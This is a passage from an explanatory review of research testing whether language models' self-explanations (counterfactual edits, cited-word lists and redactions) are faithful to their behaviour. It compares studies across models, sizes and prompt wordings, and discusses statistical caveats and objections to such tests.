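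### Does the result depend on the set-up?

Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 20 versions of each request and tested them all with Llama on house prices. None produced edits that were both valid and minimal. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference on average. When models were asked for the smallest edit on the income task, mean validity went from 36% to 34%. That comparison covers only six models because o3 ran at temperature 1 both times.

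They also replaced Gower's distance with three alternatives, again using Llama. Two rescale the features in other ways, and the third uses a separate language model to compare the meanings of the two descriptions. Under all three, validity fell from 100% to between 11% and 13%, and the excess distance fell too. The paper labels these as house price results, but the row for Gower's distance exactly matches Llama's income results, so either the label or that row must be wrong. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, because the trade-off appears in both datasets.

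### Why the models miss the boundary

If a model's answers shifted from one run to the next, there would be no fixed boundary to find. The test with 50 rewordings described earlier makes this explanation unlikely, although it covered only one model and one dataset.

Another possibility is that the models can't calculate the distances. To check, the researchers gave each model a house and four random alternatives and asked which alternative was closest, so guessing would score 25%. Over 1,000 trials, the four models that don't reason before answering scored between 58% and 72%. The two DeepSeek models scored about 99% and 100%, and o3 got every trial right. Poor arithmetic therefore can't explain why half or more of o3's smallest edits failed. It may not be the main problem for the models that scored lower either, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored only 71% on distances but had the highest validity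 on income.

The researchers also read some of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning and found every distance calculation in it correct. In a longer appendix example from a later experiment, however, the model adds up the change in each feature but never divides by four, so it gives 0.053 for a distance that should be 0.013. This error doesn't change the order of the candidates, because it multiplies every distance by four.

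That leaves the possibility that the models don't predict their own answers. In 30 randomly chosen pieces of reasoning about house prices, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to, and it often wrote as if some other system would set the price. In one printed example, it had to change a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors to lower its price. It reasoned that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and settled on 2,000 square feet, two bathrooms and two floors without considering what it would answer itself. Written reasoning may not reflect everything a model computes, so this evidence is only suggestive.

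Mayne and colleagues then told the model to make such predictions. Their prompt had six steps:

1. Propose an edit.
2. Imagine seeing the edited data in a new context and predict the answer.
3. Decide whether the edit would flip the original answer.
4. If so, try a smaller edit. If not, try a larger one.
5. Repeat this for at least five different edits.
6. Choose the smallest one that should work.

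This way of searching depends on the model's predictions being right, and the researchers noticed that they were often wrong, although they didn't measure how often. In one case, the model predicted that a 10,000-square-foot house would fall below $1,500,000 in price if it were 500 square feet smaller. The model followed the steps, but validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, about 30 more houses out of 1,600, and the excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

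Adding self-prediction to the model's reasoning barely helped, so its absence from the original reasoning can't be the whole problem. The predictions also have to be accurate. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach this skill, since it doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. A tester who needs the smallest edit can follow the same steps but send each candidate to the model and use its actual answer instead of a predicted one.

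### Newer models and training for self-prediction

All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. Several 2026 studies address related questions.

*Would this change your answer?* reports that training can improve self-prediction. The researchers showed each model one of its own conversations with a proposed change to the prompt, and trained it to say whether the change would alter its behaviour. The trained models also improved on kinds of prompts not in the training data. However, the questions left out borderline cases, which a model has to judge correctly to find the smallest edit. A change counted as having an effect if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved it by 15 or less.

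Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion about self-explanations, but they ask a different question. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, mostly on records like those above. A second model saw an answer about one record and predicted the first model's answer about a similar record, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

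normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20 = 25% of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations helped. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them.

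The two sets of results are compatible. An explanation such as "his age and cholesterol put him at risk" can help someone guess the model's answer for a much younger patient, even if the model cannot predict the age at which its answer would change.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) comes closer to testing knowledge of the boundary. The researchers gave a model 20 two-feature datasets, asked it for predictions and the rule behind them, and drew the boundary that the stated rule implied. They call the results "mixed, but mostly cautionary".

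### Larger tables and failed edits

Complete tables have to be very small. The client profiles in the advisor experiment had 18 fields, and if each field had only five possible values, there would be almost four trillion combinations. Complete tables also include unlikely rows, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and the nearest row that changes the model's answer may be one of them. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on realistic data because there are more directions in which to search. That seems likely, but their experiment on small tables can't test it.

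On a larger table, a tester can still show that an edit is too big by restoring the changed fields one at a time, as with masked words, and asking the model again each time. If the edit works with one field restored, it was not minimal, and it was too large by at least the distance that restoring the field removes. If every restoration undoes the flip, the edit may still not be minimal, because a smaller change to the same fields, or a change to a different field, might also have worked.

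The failed edits need a measure too. Because excess distance ignores them, the figures for the two requests describe different sets of rows, and the rows that remain after the second request are probably the easy ones near the boundary. Exact match includes every row, but it gives a near miss the same zero as a hopeless edit. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hope that others will design a measure to fill it. One simple option is

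shortfall = distance from the failed edit to the nearest row with the target answer

In the income example, an edit that raised the age to 33 would fall two years short, a shortfall of (2/79)/2 = 0.013. Reporting results separately for rows near the boundary and rows far from it would also help, because a model that only makes small changes to its inputs would do well on the first group and fail on the second.

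### When a larger edit is more useful

As Wachter and colleagues noted, the smallest edit is not always the most useful. In the income example, the smallest edit that flips the answer requires the person to be ten years older. Suppose that raising her education by three steps, from a high school diploma to at least a year of college, would also have flipped the answer. That edit's distance would be 0.065 instead of 0.063, but she could start working toward it now.

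Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, gave 20 crowd workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two edits that would have led to approval. The workers chose the closer edit about 64% of the time. The researchers used only pairs in which the closer edit changed when they weighted distance by how hard they thought each change would be, so this figure is not a general estimate of how often people prefer the closest edit. In the comments, one worker said they would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, which the researchers had not anticipated when they set the weights.

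In a second study, with 41 participants, the researchers estimated separate weights for each person and a limit on how much of each change they would accept. These weights and limits predicted 84% of the participants' choices. A tester can add such weights to Gower's distance by multiplying each feature's term by the difficulty of changing that feature, then look for the nearest flip using the weighted distance.

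Other studies offer mixed evidence on whether closer edits serve people better. In an exploratory survey, *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) found that people preferred more distant edits because these seemed to offer a detailed plan of action. But in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), novices doing an abstract learning task benefited more from the closest edits than from edits an algorithm had restricted to plausible values. The results may differ because someone learning how a system behaves needs to see where its answers change, while someone planning what to do next may want more guidance.

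A rejected applicant also has a reason to go past the boundary. Llama's answers were least stable right beside it, so an edit that only just works may fail after a small change in the prompt. To allow for this, a tester could get Llama's answer for each row under 50 wordings of the prompt, count the row as a flip only if at least 45 wordings produce the target answer, and measure the excess distance from the nearest such row.

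## Comparing models, tasks and prompt wordings

One model may score higher than another because it explains itself better, because its inputs were easier, or because the task or prompt happened to favor it. A statistical calculation can rule out luck in the sample of inputs, but checking the effect of the task and the prompt requires repeating the test with other tasks and prompts.

### When the sample is too small to rank two models

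On DiscrimEval, the set of 70 yes/no decisions about people, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report a validity of 90% for Llama-3.3-70B and 84% for three other models, including Gemma-2-27B. That is 63 scenarios against 59. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With these numbers, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.90 × 0.10)/70 + (0.84 × 0.16)/70] = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. The 6-point gap is barely larger than one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 17 points. Llama could be far better than Gemma or slightly worse, so the result doesn't support a ranking.

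The formula assumes that each model had its own sample, but both models saw the same 70 scenarios. Counting the scenarios that only one model passed would be more accurate. The paper doesn't give results for individual scenarios, but the strongest case for Llama that the totals allow is that it passed every scenario Gemma passed and four more. If the models were equally good, all four would favor the same model one time in eight, so even this case is weak evidence of a difference between them.

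With about 250 scenarios, a 6-point gap would equal two standard errors. The researchers made every person a 20-year-old white woman, leaving out DiscrimEval's versions of the scenarios with other ages, genders and races. Adding those versions would provide much less information than adding new scenarios, because they would be near copies of the same 70 decisions.

The same gap would be stronger evidence on a larger dataset. It would be about two standard errors on the 277 RTE items that Madsen and colleagues used and about 20 on their 25,000 film reviews, counting all items before they discarded any. Some gaps are convincing even with 70 scenarios, such as the one between Llama-3.3-70B's 90% and Llama-3.1-8B's 33%.

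### Ten models from 1 to 72 billion parameters

Kalyvas and colleagues designed their 2026 study to isolate the effect of size. They tested four Llama 3 and six Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on e-SNLI, where the model says whether one sentence implies another. The researchers requested the label-flipping edit in three ways:

- **Plain:** a new conversation gives the model its earlier label and asks for a minimal edit.
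- **Shared conversation:** the request follows the model's first answer in the same conversation.
- **Reasons first:** the model lists the words that caused the label, then edits only words from that list.

These are the flip rates, in percent:

| Model | Films: plain | Films: shared | Films: reasons first | e-SNLI: plain | e-SNLI: shared | e-SNLI: reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 10.8 |
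| Llama 3B | 43.7 | 47.7 | 46.2 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 85.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 93.5 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 90.3 |
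| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 92.0 |

Across these 60 scores, size and flip rate have a Spearman rank correlation of 0.87. In a regression that controls for task, family and prompt, flip rate rises by 11.9 percentage points for each doubling in size (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7). But the 60 scores come from only ten models, and each model's six scores tend to rise and fall together, so the interval is too narrow if the regression treats them as independent. Kalyvas and colleagues call these figures descriptive.

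Gains also differ from the average depending on model size and task. On film reviews with the plain prompt, Qwen's flip rate rises by 43 points between 3 and 7 billion parameters but by only 2 points between 32 and 72 billion, although each step is slightly more than a doubling. With the same reviews and prompt, Llama gains less than 3 points between 8 and 70 billion, but it gains 22 on e-SNLI. A second regression, which estimates that each doubling in size doubles the odds of a flip, fits this pattern better. By that estimate, doubling a model's size would raise a flip rate of 20% to 33%, but a rate of 90% only to 95%.

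As with Llama-3.1-8B on the census profiles, the smallest models may have scored low because they gave nearly every text the same label. The paper doesn't report how often each model gave each label, so readers can't separate skill at classifying from skill at editing in these scores.

Changing the prompt can reverse the ranking of two models. On film reviews, Llama 8B trails Qwen 72B by 14 points with the plain prompt but leads by almost 12 in a shared conversation. Every film score in the table is a multiple of 1/199, so there were apparently 199 reviews. That puts the standard error of each gap at about 3 points, and both gaps are too large to attribute to sampling error. A tester who tried only one prompt would have drawn a confident conclusion about the two models that the other prompt contradicts.

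The e-SNLI results may have a separate problem, because the two sentences being compared may have been swapped, at least in the printed example. The model there answers "yes" when asked whether "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a field, but the implication runs the other way.

### Overlap with the words people marked

Kalyvas and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models edited the words that people would consider important. Both datasets come from the ERASER benchmark, so human annotators had already marked the relevant passages. A program finds the smallest set of replacements, deletions and insertions that turns the original into the edited text, then calculates what the researchers call evidence-supported modification precision:

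ESMP = (changes inside the marked passages) / (all changes)

Suppose people marked "wonderful" and "clever" in the invented film review, and the model replaced "wonderful", "clever" and "ending". Two of the three replaced words were marked, so ESMP is 0.67. ESMP leaves out marked words that the model didn't replace, because counting them would reward larger edits.

ESMP also rises with model size, with a correlation of 0.78 and a gain of 3.2 points for each doubling of size. Averaged over the three prompts, ESMP on film reviews rises from 0.298 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.585 for the largest. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own predictions.

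That conclusion goes too far, because overlap with human marks measures plausibility. If a model called the invented review positive because of its surprise ending, the most faithful edit would change the ending and score zero. A score of 0.5 is also hard to judge without knowing what share of the text people marked. If they marked half the words, random changes would score about 0.5. A useful baseline would be the score from making the same number of changes at random places in each text.

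### Naming the reasons before editing

Averaging the published scores over the ten models and both tasks lets us compare the three prompts. Closeness is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text, so a higher value means a smaller edit.

| Prompt | Flip rate | Closeness | ESMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61.8% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Shared conversation | 65.4% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
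| Reasons first | 62.9% | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Asking for reasons first made the edits smaller and more like the changes people would make. It gave the best closeness and the best ESMP, each in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Much of this is probably due to the prompt's instruction to change only a minimal set of the words the model has just listed.

Kalyvas and colleagues also write that this prompt makes the edits less faithful, but that depends on the comparison. The prompt's flip rate was lower than in a shared conversation in 13 of the 20 combinations, but higher than with the plain prompt in 11. Their abstract's statement that it "does not consistently improve faithfulness" fits the numbers better. The clearest losses were in the three largest Qwen models, which did worse than with the plain prompt on both tasks, by 7 to 11 points on film reviews. Perhaps these models could usually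 find an edit that worked when they were free to change anything, and restricting them to the listed words made this harder.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on seven models. They also told the models to name the parts of the input behind the answer and then alter only those parts. These are simple averages of the models' validity in fresh sessions at temperature 0:

| Dataset | Plain request | Reasons first | Models whose validity fell |
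|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | 71% | 51% | 7 of 7 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 87% | 74% | 6 of 7 |
| FolkTexts (income) | 47% | 38% | 4 of 7 |
| Financial posts | 79% | 76% | 4 of 7 |
| Sentence pairs | 68% | 68% | 4 of 7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 5% | 14% | 5 of 7 |

Validity fell in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, which is stronger evidence of a decline than Kalyvas and colleagues provide. The rise on GSM8K comes entirely from Mistral-Small-24B's unstable score of 74%. The average for the other models falls from 6% to 4%.

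The average for sentence pairs stayed the same, but some models' scores changed a lot. Gemma-2-27B rose from 23%, the lowest score of the seven, to 72%, while the smaller Gemma model fell from 91% to 67%. On income, Gemma-2-27B fell from 100% to 46%. Each dataset has several hundred items, so sampling error can't explain changes this large. How well Gemma-2-27B explains itself therefore depends on both the task and the prompt.

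The edits did not reliably become smaller in this study either. Among the edits that worked, the distance from the original fell for six of the seven models on SST2, but it rose from 5 to 64 (on a scale of 0 to 100) for Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K. A tester who wants small edits can try asking for reasons first, but should also report validity under the plain request.

### Changes of wording that should not matter

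Asking for reasons adds a step to the task. Madsen and colleagues tried smaller changes on Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023 whose scores now belong to history. They tested six versions of the request for each type of explanation by combining three personas with two variants of another detail:

| Feature of the prompt | Variants | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Ask what the sentiment is, what "you" would call it, or what "a human" would call it | Little |
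| Mask | [REDACTED] or [REMOVED] | Little |
| Target of an edit | Name the new answer, or ask for the opposite of the current one | Little, except on bAbI-1 and MCTest |

The exceptions are the two multiple-choice tasks, where several answers count as a success if the prompt doesn't name a target. A change in the score on these tasks may be unrelated to how well the model understood the request.

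Madsen and colleagues tried the personas partly because addressing the model as "you" might matter if it could predict its own behaviour. The lack of an effect is only weak evidence that it can't, because they also changed the persona in the classification prompt. When they asked for an edit that would change a human's label, they also asked how a human would label the result. A better test would ask for an edit that would change a human's answer, then ask for the model's own answer. If those edits changed the model's answer as often as edits intended to change it, the model would have gained nothing from knowing whose answer it had to change.

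Explanations can also differ greatly when pass rates are similar. When Madsen and colleagues named "positive" as the target for the Ned Kelly review, Llama 2 replaced its 50 words with almost 90 words of praise, saying that the American setting "only adds to the wild west atmosphere". When they asked for the opposite sentiment, it kept the review's structure and reversed nearly every statement, so that an Irish Ned had an Australian accent. Both versions passed, but a reader would learn different things from each and could not tell from either which change had mattered.

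Madsen and colleagues consider even one wording that produces unfaithful explanations a significant problem, because ordinary users won't know which wording works best. Reporting the worst score alongside the average would reflect this concern. But the worst of several scores is partly due to chance. If six wordings each had a true pass rate of 70% on 277 items, and their sampling errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would be about 66 or 67% on average.

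Paraphrasing a prompt, as Mayne and colleagues also did, is a useful robustness check. But results from prompts that request different things, such as any edit or the smallest edit, should stay separate.

### The best type of explanation for each model family

On film reviews, Madsen and colleagues found that the most faithful type of explanation depended on the model. Edits were the most faithful for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and redactions for Falcon 40B.

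It's less clear that the families differ in self-knowledge. A model that readily answers "unknown" has an advantage on lists and redactions but not on edits. Model size also differed, since Mistral's only model had 7 billion parameters and Falcon's larger one had 40 billion. Because the researchers discarded wrong answers, each model was scored on a different set of reviews.

The ranking didn't hold on other tasks either, since Llama 2 70B did better with lists than with edits on RTE and bAbI-1. A fairer comparison of model families would use models of similar size, score them on the reviews they all classified correctly, and subtract each model's rate of "unknown" answers after random masking.

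### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Studies of size give conflicting answers, partly because they measure different things:

| Study | Models | Measure | Direction as models get larger or stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | Five from 2023, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Pass rate for edits, lists and redactions | Generally up, but not for Falcon |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Three pairs, 7 to 70 billion | Validity | Larger model ahead in 12 of 18 comparisons |
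| *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) | 75 from 13 families, 0.5 to 72 billion | Whether explanations reflect the effects of changes to the input | Up within each family |
| Mayne and colleagues, 2025 | Seven, 27 billion and up where known | Edits that are both valid and minimal | No clear trend |
| Mayne and colleagues, 2026 | 18, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | How much explanations help others predict the model | Up for Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, unclear for proprietary models |
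| Kalyvas and colleagues | Ten from 2024, 1 to 72 billion | Flip rate | Up, about 12 points per doubling |

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* covers by far the most models and reports that faithfulness rises with performance on the task. But it measures what explanations mention, so it can't show whether larger models write better counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues' 2026 paper cites two more studies. Parcalabescu and Frank found mixed results, while Matton and colleagues found that larger models did worse.

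Counting how often the larger model wins can mislead, as the model pairs in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' study show. The larger Llama model had higher validity than the smaller one on all six datasets, but the larger Mistral model did on only two. The larger Llama model was also newer, version 3.3 rather than 3.1. Kalyvas and colleagues' Llama models also differ in both size and version, with the two smallest from version 3.2 and the others from 3.1.

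Most of the clear improvements with size appear in comparisons that start from very small models. In Mayne and colleagues' 2026 results, highly misleading explanations fell from 15.1% for a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 7.4% for one with 32 billion. Among proprietary models, the larger one did not always have the lower rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower rate than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (6.4% against 8.8%), but Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than Gemini 3 Flash (7.8% against 5.8%). Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly and that size stops mattering much past a modest level of ability. The improvement also levels off in Kalyvas and colleagues' film results, so many of the studies may disagree only because they cover different ranges of size.

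More reasoning has not reliably made up for a model's smaller size. Mayne and colleagues report only limited gains from it. When GPT-5.4 reasoned more, it left out fewer important factors, but the order it put them in didn't steadily improve.

Pawar and colleagues seem to have tested the newest models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When scoring the risk of prompts, Sonnet 5 ordered its cited factors much better than Haiku 4.5, with a correlation of 0.598 against 0.069, but no Claude model was so clearly ahead on the advisor task. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test on models released since mid-2026. Kalyvas and colleagues' paper is recent, but the models in it date from 2024, so its figure of 12 points per doubling may not apply to current systems.

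### Editing well without knowing the boundary

The results may conflict because larger models are better at editing but no better at locating their own decision boundaries. This is an inference from several studies, none of which tested it directly.

Some of the evidence fits. Turning a positive review into a negative one mainly requires good writing, and flip rates on such tasks rise steeply with size. Finding the smallest edit that changes a prediction requires the model to know where its answer switches, and there Mayne and colleagues found no clear link with general ability. These are the shares of rows for which the open-weight models found the nearest flip when asked for the smallest edit, averaged over the three datasets:

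| Model | Parameters | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen) | 32 billion | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama) | 70 billion | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 9.0% |

The smallest of the four did best, and among all seven models only o3 did better, at 22.5%.

But these models come from different families and range only from 27 to 70 billion parameters. Flip rates on film reviews barely change over that range either. Smaller models might be much worse at finding the boundary, in which case both skills would improve with size and then level off. Exact match is also an imperfect measure of boundary knowledge, because it rewards tiny edits on rows near the boundary.

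Checking the hypothesis requires running both tests on one model family. The six Qwen 2.5 models would suit this because their flip rates vary widely. If the hypothesis is right, validity after a plain request should rise with model size on the small tables of incomes and house prices, while exact matches should stay low and roughly constant, including for rows far from the boundary. If exact matches also rise, larger models must be getting better at finding the boundary, or at least at guessing where a typical model's boundary lies.

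Exchanging the edits between models would help to separate those possibilities. Each model would label the edits written by the others as well as its own, using only texts that both models originally labelled the same way. The quantity of interest is

own-model advantage = (flip rate when the writer labels its own edits) − (flip rate when other models label them)

Having models classify each other's edits would require no new explanations, only more classifications of edits they have already written. If Qwen 72B's edits flip 94% of its own answers and 93% of another strong model's, it could have achieved its high score without special knowledge of itself. If Llama 1B's film edits flip Qwen 72B's answers but not Llama 1B's own, then Llama 1B can write a suitable edit, and its failure lies in how it classifies the result.

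## Interpreting a pass and a failure

If a model lists "wonderful" and "clever" as the words it needed to judge the invented film review, but still answers "positive" every time after a program masks them, its explanation was wrong about its behaviour. The model may still be able to explain itself, because another prompt, or another reply to the same prompt, might have given a complete list. Madsen and colleagues make this point about their own results and therefore consider a failure less informative than a pass.

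How much a pass or a failure matters depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester wants to know whether a model can ever explain an answer correctly, one genuine success shows that it can, and no number of failures can prove that it can't. But someone who has been refused a loan wants to know whether to trust the explanation they were given, and for that purpose failures matter more. One failure disproves the claim that the model's explanations are always right, while 60 passes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence.

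The model may also have failed because it misunderstood the request. Madsen and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but argue that a high score on at least one dataset shows the model understood the prompts well enough. That argument is doubtful when the high score is for classification, which uses a different prompt. Llama 2 classified the Ned Kelly review correctly, then blanked out names and places when asked to redact the important words. The cause makes little difference to a user, since the explanation is wrong either way.

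A pass shows that the claim held for this intervention. If the model answers "unknown" once the cited words are masked, it could not judge that review without them, at least when the mask marker replaces them. *Necessary or Sufficient?*, the study of financial advisors and risk scores, likewise limits its conclusions to observable behaviour rather than internal reasoning. Two models could pass with the same list of cited words even if one counts positive words and the other weighs the review as a whole.

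A pass with one type of explanation is little evidence about the others. To get broader evidence, Madsen and colleagues suggest training a model to write better counterfactuals and then testing whether its word lists and redactions improve too.

### When general knowledge is enough

The most serious objection to relying on a pass is that the model may have produced its explanation without using any information about how it classifies reviews. Anyone who reads English can pick "wonderful" and "clever" out of the review, or rewrite it as a complaint. If the model classifies reviews as people do, such explanations will usually pass.

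In the 2024 masking experiments by Randl and colleagues, words chosen by people predicted the models' behaviour at least as well as the words the models cited.

How much a pass says about self-knowledge depends on how often general knowledge would have been enough. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of a pass with self-knowledge) / (chance of a pass with general knowledge alone)

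Suppose, with invented rates, that a model with self-knowledge would pass 95% of the time on any task. If a model using only general knowledge would pass 90% of the time on film reviews, a pass is about 1.06 times as likely with self-knowledge as without it, which makes it almost no evidence of self-knowledge. If the model using only general knowledge would pass just 40% of the time on census profiles, a pass there is about 2.4 times as likely with self-knowledge, so it is stronger evidence. Tasks with obvious answers are therefore poor tests of self-knowledge, because a model can often pass them without it.

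Madsen and colleagues reply that an explanation can be faithful without self-knowledge. This is correct by the definition used here, because faithfulness concerns what determined the answer, not how the model found out. Similarly, a doctor can correctly diagnose her own cough from a textbook without any special insight into her lungs.

But explanations based on general knowledge are reliable only when the model behaves as people expect. Few people would guess that the word "women's" in front of "chess club" had counted against a job applicant, so a model working from general knowledge would probably cite the applicant's degree or experience instead. It would miss the kind of influence an employer or regulator most needs to know about, so it matters whether a model's good scores come from general knowledge.

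Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge to expect from language models. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that models are poor at modelling themselves, while *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* cites it as evidence that they can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. Both could be true, because a model that can estimate whether its answer is correct may still be unable to identify which words led to it.

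### Explanations written by another model

A tester can separate the two sources of knowledge by having a second model write explanations for the first model's answers:

1. Select the inputs to which both models gave the same answer.
2. Ask each model for the same number of important words.
3. Mask each list in a separate copy of the input.
4. Have the first model classify both copies in fresh sessions, and compare the pass rates.

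If the first model's lists pass 70% of the time and the second model's lists pass 68%, general knowledge can account for nearly all of the first model's score. If the second model's lists pass only 45% of the time, the first model's lists contain information that the second model lacked. The second model should be at least as capable as the first, because almost any self-explanation will look good compared with a weak model's lists.

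Equal pass rates would not prove that the first model lacks self-knowledge, because two models trained on similar text may rely on the same words. Each model can then describe the other by describing itself.

None of the deletion and redaction studies described above exchanged explanations between models. Mayne and colleagues did so in their 2026 paper, using normalized simulatability gain, the share of the possible improvement in prediction that an explanation delivers. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These are the gains, averaged over the top three models in each family:

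| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Self-explanations helped more than outsiders' explanations in every family, and none of the intervals includes zero. But the outsiders' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from general knowledge, and a little from something specific to the model.

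One example shows what that extra information can be. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. In their explanations, GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models then gave different answers about a similar employee with more education and more years at the company. All five models that predicted these answers were right when they had read the answering model's own explanation and wrong when they had read the other model's.

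Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Access to the model's own written reasoning can't be the only cause, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason before answering and still had an advantage. But in an online summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that models may have learned facts about themselves during training. For example, GPT-5.2 might have learned that it tends to give weight to length of service, without being able to observe how it reached a particular answer.

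The result doesn't apply directly to removal tests, because this measure doesn't remove anything. The researchers select another record that differs from the original in one or two features, regardless of which features the explanation cites. An explanation can therefore score well by conveying the model's general tendencies, even if deleting the cited factor would leave the answer unchanged.

The gain also depends on which model makes the predictions. When the answer stayed the same, one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% of the time with one. Part of the gain came from reducing this tendency to predict too many changes, which has no equivalent in a deletion test.

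### Consistency and internal reasoning

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) objects that tests of this kind measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A model might produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks and got widely different results, which would be surprising if all the tests measured the same property.

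Part of the reply is in their own paper, where they call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A failure therefore still counts against an explanation, unless noise or the masks caused it. The objection limits what a tester can conclude from a pass, but for many purposes that limited conclusion is enough. Someone told that a higher income would have secured the loan mainly needs to know whether the system would then have approved it, whatever happens inside the system.

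Looking inside the model would not settle whether an explanation is faithful either. Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and they describe it as only a small step towards measuring faithfulness. They also concede that it is unclear how much the two processes could differ before an explanation should count as unfaithful.

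*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that self-explanations have no special authority and are "outputs like any other". That is a good reason to test a self-explanation before believing it. But it can still be checked without special authority, just as a weather forecast can be checked against the weather.

### Three objections to the tests themselves

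In their July 2026 opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. They give three reasons, each against an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified in such tests.

Language models are not deterministic, so the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Herrewijnen and colleagues see this as a problem for the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A self-consistency check doesn't need that assumption, because it compares one model's behaviour with its own claim. Randomness can still produce false passes and failures. That is a strong reason not to rely on single runs, but not a strong reason to reject the tests, because repeat runs measure how often these errors occur.

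Models are also sensitive to small changes in the prompt, such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation. This makes a flip after a deletion harder to interpret, because it may have little to do with the meaning of the deleted words. The random-word control shows how often any disturbance would have changed the answer. But a complete explanation would have to mention some of this sensitivity, even when the answer changed only because a comma was deleted.

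Their remaining reason is that changing the input is unreliable. A model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, so it may keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness. An explanation should fail if it cites words the model didn't need.

The same objection is stronger against counterfactuals, because the model writes the text that it will later classify. The model may respond to patterns in that text regardless of what the edit says. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which models preferred their own writing when judging texts. It isn't clear that this preference would turn a "positive" into a "negative", but a tester can check by having another model reword the edited review before the final classification. Exchanging edits between models doesn't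 avoid the problem, since a model may do better on its own edits only because it wrote them.

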